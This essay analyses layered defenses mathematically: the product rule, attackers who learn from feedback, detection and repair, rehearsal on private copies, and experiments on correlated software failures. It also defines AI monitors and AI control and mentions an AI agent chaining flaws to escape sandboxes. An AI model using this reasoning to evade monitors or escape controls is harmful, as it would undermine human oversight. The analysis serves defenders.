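# How cheap automated search weakens layered defenses

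## What layered defense promises and what it assumes

Defense in depth means protecting something with several barriers or checks, called layers, so that it stays protected if one fails. Nuclear engineers, hospitals and almost every organization that runs computers rely on it. It is appealing largely because no single layer has to be very good. In principle, a handful of mediocre layers can stop nearly everything, and each extra layer multiplies the effort an attacker needs. That effort multiplies only under a few conditions, and cheap automated search for weaknesses makes all of them less likely to hold.

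Surgeons occasionally operate on the wrong side of a patient. *Swiss Cheese Model*, an explainer from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), lists three checks against this: a convention for marking left and right on X-ray films, a rule that the surgeon signs the correct site when first meeting the patient, and a second look at the records and the signature in the operating room. A mislabeled film does no harm if either later check catches the mistake.

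*Multi-layered phishing mitigations* (2024), from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes a real case in which a financial company of about 4,000 staff received 1,800 emails carrying malicious software disguised as an urgent invoice. An email filter stopped 1,750. Of the 50 that reached inboxes, staff ignored or reported 36 and clicked on 14. Thirteen of those clicks did not cause an infection because the company kept its machines up to date. One machine was infected, but the company blocked the software from contacting its operator and cleaned the machine within a few hours. Every layer missed something, and the NCSC guidance behind the case, *Phishing attacks*, says that no training can teach people to spot every such email.

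### Trenches, reactors and Swiss cheese

*Historical Review and Observations of Defense-in-Depth* (Drouin, Wagner and colleagues, 2016), written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), traces the idea to the military practice of delaying an enemy with several lines instead of relying on one strong one. In NRC's *Defense in Depth*, the commission's historian, Thomas Wellock, describes the deep systems of linked trenches and strong points that French and German armies dug in the First World War. The people responsible for the wartime plutonium reactors at Hanford, Washington, then borrowed the language. Hanford's "lines of defense" included trained operators, sealed fuel rods, shielding walls, backup cooling and a "last ditch" device that would have destroyed the reactor to save the operators' lives. The phrase "defense in depth" seems to have entered nuclear work at Hanford in 1958,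 and Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, applied it to civilian reactors in a 1965 letter to Congress.

Computer security has used the term loosely since the 2000s. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) finds several overlapping meanings, one of which is a series of zones that an intruder must cross: the perimeter, the network, the individual machine, the application and finally the data. Lohn's *Defense in Depth* (2019) distinguishes two ways to use such layers. In a blockade, the defender wants enough layers that no attacker gets past them all. In a delay strategy, every layer may eventually fall, but slowly enough for the defender to notice and respond. The phishing case had some of both, since the filter and the updates blocked attacks and the reports from staff gave the company its first sign that anything had got through.

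Most safety professionals picture layered defenses as slices of Swiss cheese, a comparison the psychologist James Reason made in *Human error* (2000). Each slice has holes that keep opening, shutting and moving, and an accident usually happens only when the holes in many slices line up for a moment. Reason attributed the holes to active failures and latent conditions. Active failures are the slips and rule-breaking of people on the spot. Latent conditions are weaknesses that designers and managers built in long before, such as understaffing or alarms that nobody trusts.

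In Reason's own explanation, understaffing can make holes in several slices together, so the holes are not always scattered at random in each slice separately, as the picture may suggest. The surgical example has the same problem. AHRQ points out that in an emergency the surgeon may first meet the patient in the operating room, a hurried technologist may mislabel the film, and an unconscious patient cannot take part in signing the site, so all three checks can fail at once. The emergency is a common cause, meaning one fact, fault or assumption that makes several layers fail together.

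### The product rule

The arithmetic behind layering fits on one line. In the notation of *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), layer $i$ misses an attack with probability $m_i$. If the layers fail independently, the probability that all $n$ of them miss it is

$$m_1 \times m_2 \times \dots \times m_n.$$

Layers fail independently if an attack that gets past one is no more likely to get past another. If five independent layers each miss one attack in ten, together they miss $0.1^5$, or one in 100,000. An attacker needs ten attempts on average to get past one such layer and 100,000 to get past all five, so using five times as many layers multiplies the expected number of attempts by 10,000.

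*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) extends the example to ten safeguards that each fail one time in ten. If their failures are independent, all ten fail together only once in ten billion, which is far better than a single safeguard that fails once in a hundred. But if they fail in exactly the same circumstances, the chance of total failure is one in ten, the same as with only one of them.

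Most real stacks will fall between these extremes, and even a small overlap can make the stack much weaker. Suppose one attack in a hundred beats all five layers by exploiting a weakness they share, while the layers fail independently against the rest. Each layer, tested alone, could still miss only one attack in ten. The five together would let through about one in a hundred, a thousand times the rate the product rule gives. Nearly all of these joint misses, meaning attacks that two or more layers fail to stop, would have the same cause.

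In the phishing figures, 50/1,800 × 14/50 × 1/14 equals 1/1,800 because the NCSC counted each layer's misses only among the emails that earlier layers had let through. Rates measured this way always multiply to the right total, whether or not the layers are independent, so the figures don't confirm the rule. Independence matters when someone tests each layer separately, on a fresh batch of attacks, and multiplies the results to predict how the whole stack will do.

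### Three assumptions

Layered defenses multiply the effort an attack takes, and protect anyone by doing so, only if the layers fail independently, the attacker cannot tell which layer stopped an attempt, and the attacker either has few attempts or must spend substantial money or effort on each one.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that defence in depth depends on its layers failing independently, which spare layers do not guarantee. Drouin and colleagues give the example of a ship with four reasonably reliable engines, which is less likely to lose all power than a ship with one engine, however much care goes into that engine. Using different types of engine, such as nuclear steam and diesel, makes total failure less likely still, because a fault in one design is absent from the other. Researchers who have measured joint failures in software have found more of them than they would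 expect if the failures were independent.

The assumption about what the attacker can learn from each attempt gets less attention, but its failure can do as much damage. A lock with five dials of ten digits has 100,000 settings, and a thief who learns only "open" or "not open" may have to try most of them. If each dial clicks at its right digit, fifty tries are enough. The click is feedback, meaning any sign from which an attacker can learn which layer stopped an attempt or how close it came. Error messages can provide feedback, and so can differences in how long a system takes to refuse. Feedback does the most damage when a beaten layer stays beaten, because the attacker can keep the digits already found and work on the next. The numbers of tries needed for each layer are then added together instead of multiplied. Lohn has since worked out formulas for attackers who learn in this way.

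Cheaper attempts lower the total cost of an attack without changing how many attempts it takes. If getting through five layers takes 100,000 attempts, the attack costs $100 million at $1,000 per attempt, which few targets are worth. At $1 per attempt, it costs $100,000. The defender can respond by adding layers, but each one multiplies the number of attempts by ten only as long as the other two assumptions hold. Besides costing money, each attempt against a live system may alert the defender, which is why layers too weak to keep attackers out can still work in a strategy of delay.

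### Accidents and attackers

The nuclear engineers and Reason were mostly thinking about accidents. Perneger (2005), in *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, observed that the model draws attention "to randomness, as opposed to deliberate action". That emphasis suits hospitals much better than computer security, where an attacker chooses where to attack. Someone sabotaging a ship with four engines, for example, would look for the fuel tank they share, whereas a storm would damage it only by chance.

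Each miss rate in the product rule depends on the mix of attacks as well as on the layer. Suppose an email filter misses one malicious message in ten because it cannot read one kind of attachment. An attacker who sends messages of every kind gets through a tenth of the time, but one who has discovered the flaw can send only that kind of attachment and get through every time. A miss rate measured on ordinary attacks can therefore be accurate and still be a poor guide to how the filter will perform against an attacker who has had time to probe it. How much probing an attacker can do then matters a great deal.

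### What automated search changes

Automated search uses software, now often an AI agent, to propose, run and revise attempts with little human work. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, describe how the AI company Anthropic used one of its models this way in the spring of 2026. The researchers gave the agent a program and its source code and asked it to find a security flaw. The agent read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, ran the program to check, and repeated this until it reported a flaw or concluded there was none. Many copies worked in parallel, each starting from a different file so that they would not all find the same flaw. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000. They found a 27-year-old flaw, along with several dozen other findings. The run that found the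 old flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it.

Cheap automated search most clearly weakens the assumption that attempts are costly. At $20, a run that looks for a flaw costs far less than a day of an expert's time, though this is only a hint of what an attempt on a layered system would cost, since finding a flaw is not the same as attacking the system. Automated search also weakens the assumption that attackers get little feedback. An agent with its own copy of the target can run it, watch what happens and adjust repeatedly without the defender seeing any of this. This assumption is weakened less for a live system, where the attacker may learn only that an attempt failed.

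Search affects independence less directly, and the word can refer to either attempts or layers. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (Lohn, 2025) notes that older automated attacks, such as worms and networks of hijacked computers, typically all fail or all succeed against a given target because they repeat one technique. AI could make each attempt different from the last, and this independence among attempts helps the attacker. The defender benefits from independence among layers. Search does not reduce that independence, but it makes it more likely that someone, possibly the defender, will find any weakness the layers share. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to have the advantage in the long run, after a difficult transition.

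### Friction, hard barriers and other terms

Layers also differ in how they stop people. Friction makes an attack slow or tedious without ruling it out, like a login page that locks an account for an hour after five wrong passwords. A hard barrier blocks an attack outright unless the attacker finds a separate flaw, as when a phone refuses any system update without its maker's digital signature. Friction depends heavily on each attempt taking time or effort, so automated search ought to weaken it most. If a step deters attackers only because it bores them, an agent that does not get bored removes most of the protection. But Lohn points out that defenders can also slow things down on purpose, by requiring human approval for risky actions, throttling transfers or locking accounts. An hour-long account lock delays an automated agent as long as it delays a person.

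In software security, an attacker must first find a flaw and then build an exploit, a working way to use the flaw to make a system do something its owner never authorized, according to the research organization Epoch AI. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about, as the OpenBSD flaw was for 27 years. A mitigation is a built-in protection that makes a flaw harder to exploit. For example, many operating systems place a program's contents at unpredictable positions in memory, so an attacker who can corrupt the memory does not know which location to target. A sandbox is a closed environment that limits what a program or AI agent can reach. Browsers, for example, run a web page's code in a sandbox to keep it away from the user's files.

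An exploit chain uses several flaws in sequence, each getting past a different layer. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model linked four flaws into an attack that escaped both a browser's sandbox and the operating system's. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that this ability to turn flaws into building blocks and combine them into complete attacks was what had worried them most about the model. If an attacker can find and test each link separately, the work needed to build the chain is roughly the sum of the work for each link, rather than the product.

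The last two terms concern defenses against AI systems themselves. A monitor is a person, program or AI model that watches an AI system's behavior for signs of harm, such as a second model that reads every command an agent issues and flags unusual ones. In September 2026 Anthropic described more thorough monitoring and hardened test environments as a critical part of its own defense in depth. AI control refers to measures meant to keep an AI system's use safe even if the system has harmful aims. For example, a company might let a model it does not fully trust write software, but have a monitor read each change and a human review anything suspicious before the code runs.

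## Mathematical models: when costs multiply and when they add

Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, imagined a safe with ten dials of 100 settings each. A thief who tries combinations blindly needs, on average, about fifty billion billion tries, half of the $100^{10}$ possibilities. If a defect makes each dial click at its correct setting, the thief can set the dials one at a time, at about 50 tries per dial, and open the safe in about 500 tries.

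An eleventh dial would multiply the work by 100 on the sound safe and add 50 tries on the defective one. The saving depends on each dial staying set. For example, if a login code changes every minute, learning that its first digit is 7 helps little a minute later.

### The Wi-Fi PIN and double encryption

Wi-Fi Protected Setup let people configure a home router by typing an eight-digit PIN. Eight digits allow 100 million PINs, but the CERT Coordination Center's *WiFi Protected Setup (WPS) PIN brute force vulnerability* (2011), a public warning, explained why a guesser needed far fewer tries. The last digit was a checksum that anyone could calculate from the other seven, which left ten million PINs. The router's reply to a wrong PIN also revealed whether the first four digits were right. A guesser therefore needed at most 10,000 tries for the first half and 1,000 for the three unknown digits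 of the second, for a total of 11,000. The checksum reduced the maximum number of tries by a factor of ten, and checking the halves separately reduced it by a further factor of about 900.

Many routers reportedly set no limit on wrong guesses. One manufacturer, Technicolor, told the CERT Coordination Center that its routers locked for five minutes after five tries, and that trying every PIN would therefore take about 189 hours, or just under eight days. That figure applies when the two parts of the PIN can be guessed separately. If an attacker had to guess the whole PIN at once, trying all ten million possibilities at the same pace would take 19 years, which would make the lock-out a serious obstacle rather than a minor one.

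Technicolor planned to go further and lock the router after ten wrong tries until its owner reset it. Ten tries give an attacker five or six chances in a million of guessing the split PIN, compared with one in a million for an unsplit PIN. With so few attempts, the leak hardly matters, because learning that part of the PIN is correct helps only an attacker who can keep guessing.

Double encryption failed in a different way, because an attacker can search for the two keys separately. The old US Data Encryption Standard (DES) used a 56-bit key, so it had $2^{56}$ possible keys, or about 72 quadrillion. Trying every pair of independent keys would take $2^{112}$ guesses, but an attacker who has one message in both plain and encrypted form can do far less work. The attacker encrypts the plain form with every possible first key, stores the results, then decrypts the encrypted form with every possible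 second key and looks for a match among the stored results. Each half takes $2^{56}$ steps, so the two together take $2^{57}$, only twice the work of breaking a single encryption.

The attacker saves time by using memory to store a table of $2^{56}$ results. Dinur, Dunkelman and colleagues credit the attack to the cryptographers Diffie and Hellman, and point out in *Multiple Results on Multiple Encryption* that time multiplied by memory is still $2^{112}$. That is one reason to regard double encryption as better than single encryption, as *On the security of multiple encryption* does. That paper also found that a scheme that encrypts three times with two keys is not much stronger than encrypting twice.

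Further layers of encryption help surprisingly little. For an attacker with $2^n$ units of memory, where $n$ is the length of each key, Dinur and colleagues found that breaking three encryptions takes about $2^{2n}$ steps, and four take no more. Five take $2^{3n}$, and both six and seven take $2^{4n}$. If the steps for each layer multiplied, seven would take $2^{7n}$. The result assumes a cipher with no weakness and keys chosen independently, so the layers share no fault. The attacker succeeds by checking partial guesses in private, where nobody can count them or lock the attacker out. The US standards agency, NIST (2023), has since announced the withdrawal of its recommendation for triple DES from January 1, 2024.

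### Blockade and delay

The most useful general model for computer networks is Lohn's, from 2025. It starts with the blockade strategy. Let $p$ be the chance that a layer fails to stop an attempt, $n$ the number of layers and $N$ the number of attempts. If the layers are independent, one attempt gets past all of them with probability $p^n$. All $N$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p^n)^N$, so the chance of at least one breach is

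$$L = 1-(1-p^n)^N.$$

For the five layers that each miss one attempt in ten, $n = 5$ and $p = 0.1$, so a breach takes 100,000 attempts on average. That average is a poor guide to how many attempts the defender can safely allow, because the chance of a breach by then is already 63%. A defender who will accept only a one-in-a-thousand chance can allow about 100 attempts. A sixth such layer multiplies both the average and this limit by ten.

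When $L$ is small, a defender can allow roughly $L/p^n$ attempts, a number that grows exponentially with the number of layers, even if each layer is weak. In one of Lohn's illustrations, ten layers that each fail 43% of the time keep the chance of a breach in five attempts to about one in a thousand. By the same formula, 25 such layers would keep the chance that low over a million attempts.

For the delay strategy, Lohn assumes that the defender discovers intruders at a constant rate $\lambda$ and that each layer takes a time $\tau$ to beat. An intruder gets through all $n$ layers before discovery with probability

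$$e^{-\lambda\tau n}.$$

If beating one layer takes 2.3 times as long as the defender needs, on average, to notice an intruder, then $e^{-\lambda\tau}$ is 0.1. Five such layers again let through one intrusion in 100,000.

An intrusion's chance of success depends only on the ratio of the attacker's speed to the defender's. If AI makes both ten times faster, each intrusion is as likely to succeed as before, although more of them fit into a year. If only the attacker becomes ten times faster, each layer stops about one intrusion in five instead of nine in ten, and the chance of getting through all five layers rises from one in 100,000 to almost one in three. The defender would then need fifty layers to bring the chance back down to one in 100,000.

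Lohn is unsure how AI will change the relative speeds, and gives reasons why many steps may not get much faster. Software already does the scanning, phishing has to wait for people to read their email, network speed limits file transfers, and attackers often go slowly to avoid setting off alarms. These reasons hold for those steps, but they are less reassuring about the hours a human intruder spends working out what to do next, where an AI agent would probably save the most time.

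### Attackers who learn

Every attempt so far has started from nothing. Lohn also considers an attacker for whom a beaten layer stays beaten, like a dial on Simon's defective safe. In the extreme case, each layer holds once and the attacker then knows how to defeat it, so five layers take ten attempts. More generally, an attacker who beats a layer with probability $p$ on each try fails $(1-p)/p$ times, on average, before succeeding. Over $n$ layers, the expected number of failures is

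$$\frac{n(1-p)}{p}.$$

For the five-layer example, that is 45 failures and five successes, or 50 attempts in total, compared with 100,000 for an attacker who learns nothing. A sixth layer adds ten attempts to the 50.

Whether the attacker learns also affects which improvement helps the defender more. Suppose the defender can either add a sixth layer like the others or improve one existing layer so that it misses one attempt in a hundred instead of one in ten. Against an attacker who learns nothing, the two options are equally good because each multiplies the expected number of attempts by ten. Against an attacker who learns, the new layer adds ten expected attempts, while the improvement adds ninety.

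### What detection adds

Fifty attempts are not many, and five layers like these would hardly be worth having if nobody was watching them. Lohn therefore gives the defender a chance $d$ of detecting the attacker at each attempt. The chance of staying hidden in one attempt is $u = 1-d$, and the formula for staying hidden throughout is

$$u^{n(1-p)/p}.$$

With $d$ at 5%, this is $0.95^{45}$, so about one learning attacker in ten gets through all five layers unseen.

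The formula gives every attacker average luck. In fact some will beat a layer on the first or second try, which leaves the defender little to notice, and these lucky attackers make up a large share of those who finish. Allowing for every possible number of failures, the chance of beating one layer unseen is

$$q = \frac{p}{1-(1-p)u}.$$

In the example, $q$ is 0.69, and $0.69^5$ is about 16%. If a successful attempt can also give the attacker away, the result is about 12%. With five layers, both are fairly close to one in ten, but the gap grows quickly as layers are added.

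In this form, the attacker's chance of success is again a product, $q^n$. Detection makes the layers' effects multiply even against an attacker who learns, because the attacker has to avoid notice at every layer. If a campaign is everything an attacker does before either finishing or getting caught, each extra layer multiplies the expected number of campaigns by only about 1.5, whereas it multiplied the number of blind attempts by ten.

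Even this modest multiplication depends on what the defender does after detecting an attacker. Lohn assumes that the defender can tell from the logs which layers the attacker had beaten, and then repairs them all by resetting passwords, changing permissions and patching software. The attacker then has to start over, like Tempus, one of two watchmakers in a parable from Simon's essay. Tempus builds watches of 1,000 parts, and an unfinished watch falls to pieces whenever he puts it down to answer the phone. If the defender only ejects the intruder, the attacker keeps most of their progress, like the other watchmaker, Hora, who builds the same kind of watch in stable groups of ten parts and loses only a few parts at each call. Simon estimates that with a 1% chance of a call as each part is added, Tempus takes roughly 4,000 times as long per watch as Hora.

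The difference is large even with five layers. If the defender ejects the attacker each time but repairs nothing, the attacker still finishes after about 50 attempts, with two or three ejections along the way. With full repair, the attacker needs about 150 attempts over eight campaigns. That is only three times the work, so repair alone will not keep out a persistent attacker who loses nothing by starting again. It may be enough if each failed campaign means losing a stolen account or a valuable technique, or risking arrest.

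*Toward a Theory of Cyber Attacks* (2019) reaches a harsher conclusion for a defender who can detect and halt individual moves. Unless the chance of halting the next move climbs toward certainty as the defender observes more of them, an attacker can reach a goal $k$ steps away in time that grows only polynomially in $k$ (for example, as $k^2$) rather than exponentially. Lohn's steady 5% would not meet that condition, but his layers still multiply because each detection sends the attacker back to the start, which is a much stronger response than halting one move. The defender can start slowly, since the 2019 results also hold when it learns nothing from the first moves and begins improving later. But it has to improve fast enough against every kind of attack, because the attacker needs only one kind where it doesn't.

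### What cheapness does by itself

Suppose automated search makes each attempt a thousand times cheaper but no cleverer, faster or harder to detect, so the same budget buys a thousand times as many attempts. If each layer misses a tenth of attempts and the attacker learns nothing, three more independent layers make up for this, because $0.1^3$ is one in a thousand. If each layer missed half of all attempts, the defender would need ten more layers instead of three. Against an attacker who learns unobserved and needs ten attempts per layer, the defender needs 5,000 layers instead of five to raise the total from 50 attempts to 50,000.

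With detection and full repair, the result is in between. The table assumes that the price of a whole campaign falls a thousandfold and that successful attempts can also expose the attacker.

| Attacker in the example | Expected cost, five layers | Expected cost, six layers | Total layers needed after a thousandfold price fall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Learns nothing | 100,000 attempts | 1,000,000 attempts | 8 |
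| Learns, with nobody watching | 50 attempts | 60 attempts | 5,000 |
| Learns, with 5% detection and full repair | 8 campaigns | 13 campaigns | 22 |

No organization could run 5,000 layers, and even 22 might be impractical. Lohn notes that each layer may slow systems down, annoy users or add expense. If each layer only adds to the attacker's work instead of multiplying it, a defender would do better to remove the feedback, limit the number of attempts or make a few layers much harder to beat than to add more layers.

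Cheap attempts also make it practical to spread an attack over many victims. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) observes that attackers already accept repeated failure because they need few successes to profit, and that AI agents can probe thousands of targets at almost no extra cost. If 10,000 companies have identical five-layer defenses, an attacker who makes ten attempts on each, or 100,000 in total, has a 63% chance of breaching at least one, even without learning from earlier attempts. Each company sees only ten attempts, so a limit on attempts that would stop a determined attack on one company may never take effect.

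The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that AI was contributing to faster and larger real-world attacks, but that its effect on the number of attacks was unknown. An apparent rise could come from AI or from defenders detecting more of the attacks that were already happening.

Defenders can respond to cheap search by finding and repairing flaws faster, as well as by adding layers. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, model this as a race over a single flaw. The defender first chooses how much to spend on finding flaws and on repairing a compromised system, and the attacker then decides how much to search. Searching stops being worthwhile when

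$$m\mu \geq \frac{vr}{c},$$

where $m$ is the defender's rate of discovery, $\mu$ the rate of repair, $v$ the value to the attacker of each unit of time with a working exploit, $r$ the productivity of the attacker's search and $c$ the cost of a unit of search. If $c$ falls a thousandfold, the product of discovery and repair has to rise a thousandfold. The defender could achieve that by doing both about 32 times faster, which is a tall order but not as hopeless as running a thousand times as many layers.

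In the model, defenders do better to spend on repair when attacks are cheap. In one example, Majumdar and Chavan cut the cost of attacking to an eighth of its starting value. A defender who could invest only in discovery had an average of 0.79 units of compromised time per flaw and a total cost of 6.57. A defender who could invest in either did best by putting all the extra money into repair, which reduced the compromised time to 0.30 and the total cost to 4.10. The parameters are illustrative, so the direction of the result is more informative than its size.

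Defenders can also keep their progress from one search to the next. Majumdar and Chavan prove that if each unrepaired attack in a finite set has at least a fixed chance of discovery in every round of testing, and repairs both work and last, the defender eventually finds and repairs them all. By their bound, a million possible attacks with a 1% chance of discovery per round would take about 1,840 rounds to eliminate with 99% confidence. A thousand times as many attacks would add only about 700 rounds. The result is weaker if new features keep creating new attacks. The defender will still eventually repair each attack, but some unrepaired attacks may always remain.

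### Fifteen layers against 100,000 attackers

Lohn concludes that small increases in the number or quality of layers can offset exponential increases in the number of attackers. In his main example, 100,000 separate attackers, all of whom learn, face 15 layers. Each layer takes about 20 attempts to beat, and the defender detects 5% of attempts. An average attacker fails 285 times, so its chance of going undetected is $0.95^{285}$, or less than one in two million. The chance that any of the 100,000 finishes undetected is therefore below 5%.

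With $p$ and $d$ both at 5%, an attacker has a roughly even chance of beating each layer undetected. At even odds, about one attacker in 33,000 would beat all fifteen layers, and there are 100,000 attackers. The exact chance of at least one breach is between 87% and 99%, depending on whether successful attempts can expose the attacker. To bring it under 5%, the defender needs 21 or 22 layers.

The general conclusion still holds, since six or seven more layers make a near-certain breach unlikely, but the advice about where to spend changes. By Lohn's formula, doubling the number of layers, the attempts each one takes or the detection rate would cut the risk about equally, to around one in a hundred million. With luck included, doubling the layers to 30 cuts it to less than 0.025%, while doubling the attempts per layer or the detection rate leaves it between about 0.2% and 1.2%. Harder layers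 and better detection still help a great deal, but adding layers helps most in this example, provided they are independent.

Lohn also treats all layers as equally strong. This is a cautious choice because, for a given average miss rate, uneven layers are never weaker than equal ones, whether or not the attacker learns. For example, a learning attacker fails 98 times on average before getting past two layers that each miss 2% of attempts, but 131 times if the layers miss 1% and 3%. If the layers share weaknesses, however, multiplying their miss rates gives the wrong result.

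Assuming that attempts are independent favors the attacker. A miss rate of one in ten might mean that every attempt has a 10% chance of success, so an attacker who keeps trying will probably get through. Or it might mean that the layer lets one attacker in ten through and stops the other nine, who could repeat the same attempt 100,000 times and fail every time. Repeating an attempt against a hard barrier is just as futile until someone finds a flaw in it. Running an agent 100,000 times therefore counts as 100,000 independent attempts only if the agent keeps coming up with new ideas. The agent must also carry out a long sequence of steps without losing track of what it is doing.

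The assumption that the attackers are separate seems less safe. Lohn leaves out any sharing of information between them, because attackers would worry about defenders listening in. That is plausible for rival criminal groups, but much less so for 100,000 copies of an agent run by one group, which could learn from each other's failures. The model also leaves out a benefit to the defender of catching one intruder, since changing a stolen password shuts out everyone else who was relying on it. Copies that share everything they learn could therefore lose the use of it together if the company repairs its layers faster than they find new ways in.

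### Rehearsing on a private copy

The most important assumption is that the defender has a chance to notice every attempt. It fails when the attacker rehearses on a private copy and then approaches the real target only with methods that already work.

If the copy is accurate, an attacker facing the five-layer example makes about 50 attempts in private and only five on the live system. The chance of staying undetected is then $0.95^5$, or 77%, up from about 12% when every attempt was live. To bring it back down to 12%, the defender would have to detect about a third of live attempts instead of one in twenty. With 15 layers, 46% of attackers who had rehearsed every step would still finish undetected. Limiting the chance that any of 100,000 such attackers gets through to 5% would take 283 layers, or 15 layers with a 62% chance of detection at each live step.

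Cheap computing makes rehearsal the easiest part of an attack to expand, since private failures neither alert the defender nor run into its limits on attempts. How much this helps depends on what the attacker can copy. An attacker can buy a common firewall and practice against it, but cannot buy the target's passwords, alarm settings or staff habits. In the router case, a second router of the same model would not have the victim's PIN, so the attacker had to send guesses to the real one, where a lock-out could slow them. In the double-encryption case, the attacker already had everything needed to check a guess and could do all the searching privately.

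Most networks will have some layers of each kind. Suppose an attacker can rehearse three of the five layers but has to learn the other two on the live system, with a 5% chance of detection at every live attempt. About 37% of such attackers get through undetected. Adding a sixth layer lowers this to 35% if they can rehearse it, and to 24% if they have to learn it on the live system.

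## Experiments on whether separate safeguards fail together

The calculations so far are mostly based on the assumption that layers fail independently. The best-known test of that assumption is Knight and Leveson (1986), *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, which involved neither attackers nor AI. It examined a method in which several people write the same program separately, all the versions run side by side, and the majority answer is used. The method should be very reliable if programmers who work separately make unrelated mistakes.

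Twenty-seven students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification. The program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with each other, and accepted a program only after it had passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 programs on a million more random inputs, which they estimated equaled about twenty years of use, and compared the answers with those of a thoroughly tested reference program. Six programs never failed, and the worst was right 99% of the time.

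At least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If failures were independent, the individual failure rates would predict about 127 such inputs, so joint failures were about ten times as common as expected. Eight programs failed at once on two of the inputs. Some pairs failed together far more often than the tenfold excess suggests. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and an Irvine program that failed only 936 times in a million failed on all 323 of those inputs. If the two programs failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would be less than one.

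About half of the 45 faults appeared in two or more programs. In a preliminary analysis, every shared fault appeared in programs from both universities, so a common teacher or classroom cannot explain them. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which is true in mathematics but not on a computer that rounds its numbers. Others checked for only one of the two angles at which three points lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson suggest that testing may catch ordinary slips more easily than misconceptions, in which case the faults that remain after testing would be more alike than those present before it.

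Supporters of the method criticized the study, and the researchers answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) point out that people often cite the result as a reason not to use separate versions, although the same data show a clear benefit. Majority votes among three of the programs were, on average, about ten times more reliable than single programs, compared with roughly 600 times if the programs had failed independently. Results varied widely, and some of the three-program systems were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

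### Why separate work leads to shared failures

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown how programmers who never influence each other can still write programs that fail together. Some inputs are simply harder than others. Let $\theta(x)$ be the chance that a randomly chosen programmer's version fails on input $x$. Two programmers working separately both fail on that particular input with probability $\theta(x)^2$. The average of this over all inputs is

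$$E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta).$$

The product rule gives the squared mean. The variance is the additional probability that the safeguards fail together, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard.

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Each coin lands tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another, and the two conditions are equally likely. Either coin alone lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26% of the time instead of 25%, because a tail on one coin makes the 60% condition more likely.

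The effect can be very large in a security stack. Suppose 10% of attacks have a 90% chance of beating any given layer, while the rest have about a 1.1% chance. Each layer, tested alone, misses 10% of attacks. But 90% of the attacks that get past the first layer come from the stronger group, so the second layer misses about 81% of what reaches it. The chance that both layers miss an attack is therefore 8.1%, where 1% is the square of the mean miss rate and 7.1% is the variance in miss rate across attacks. Five layers let through about 6% of attacks, compared with 0.001% if they failed independently.

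| Number of layers | Independent layers | Same hard attacks for every layer | Same layers, attacker sends only hard attacks |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 90% |
| 2 | 1% | 8.1% | 81% |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 5.9% | 59% |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 3.5% | 35% |

An attacker who sends attacks at random needs about 17 attempts to get through all five layers, and the attack that succeeds will almost certainly be one that is hard to block. If the attacker can then produce more attacks like it, those will get through 59% of the time. So an attacker can learn most of what there is to learn from a single success, even if the defender never reveals which layer blocked the earlier attempts.

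Eckhardt and Lee calculated similar figures for majority votes, using hypothetical but plausible difficulties. In one case, five programs together failed about a hundred times less often than one, whereas the independence formula predicted they would fail more than 100,000 times less often. Getting the failure rate below one in a billion took 17 programs, not the five the formula predicted. They also found cases in which adding programs makes the vote less reliable, because most programmers get certain inputs wrong. A stack in which any layer can block an attack avoids that problem, but adding layers produces more false alarms because any layer can also block something harmless.

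### Layers that differ on purpose

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions that people develop by deliberately different methods. An input may then be hard for one method and easy for another. If the difficulties under methods A and B are $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$, the chance that both versions fail is

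$$E[\theta_A]\,E[\theta_B] + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A,\theta_B).$$

A variance is never negative, but a covariance can be. In theory, then, two versions can do better than independence.

If two layers from the example above each find a different tenth of attacks hard to catch, only 0.2% of attacks get past both. That is a fifth of the rate for independent layers and about a fortieth of the 8.1% for two layers with the same weakness. Knowing the weaknesses also helps an attacker much less, because an attack that beats one layer 90% of the time has only a 1.1% chance against the other, so it gets past both 1% of the time. These figures assume that no attack is hard for both layers, but a determined search would look for exactly that kind of attack.

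It is hard to know in advance how different two layers are. Littlewood and colleagues note that estimating how difficult each input is for a new system would take many independently developed versions of it. Separation also has drawbacks. Airbus used diverse software in its A320 family, but Boeing decided against it for the 777 because it would have restricted communication between software engineers and system engineers. That communication is an important defense against mistakes in the requirements. Separate versions cannot remove this common cause of failure, because they all follow the same requirements.

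Practical systems have had shared faults as well. Knight and Leveson mention tests at the Halden nuclear reactor project that found one shared fault, and a report of shared faults in about half of the redundant software systems in practical use in Europe. They also describe an aircraft that crashed because one mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system. The nuclear and European figures count faults, not failures, so neither gives the chance that two protections fail in the same emergency, though half is a large share for systems designed to be redundant.

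### Shared errors among language models

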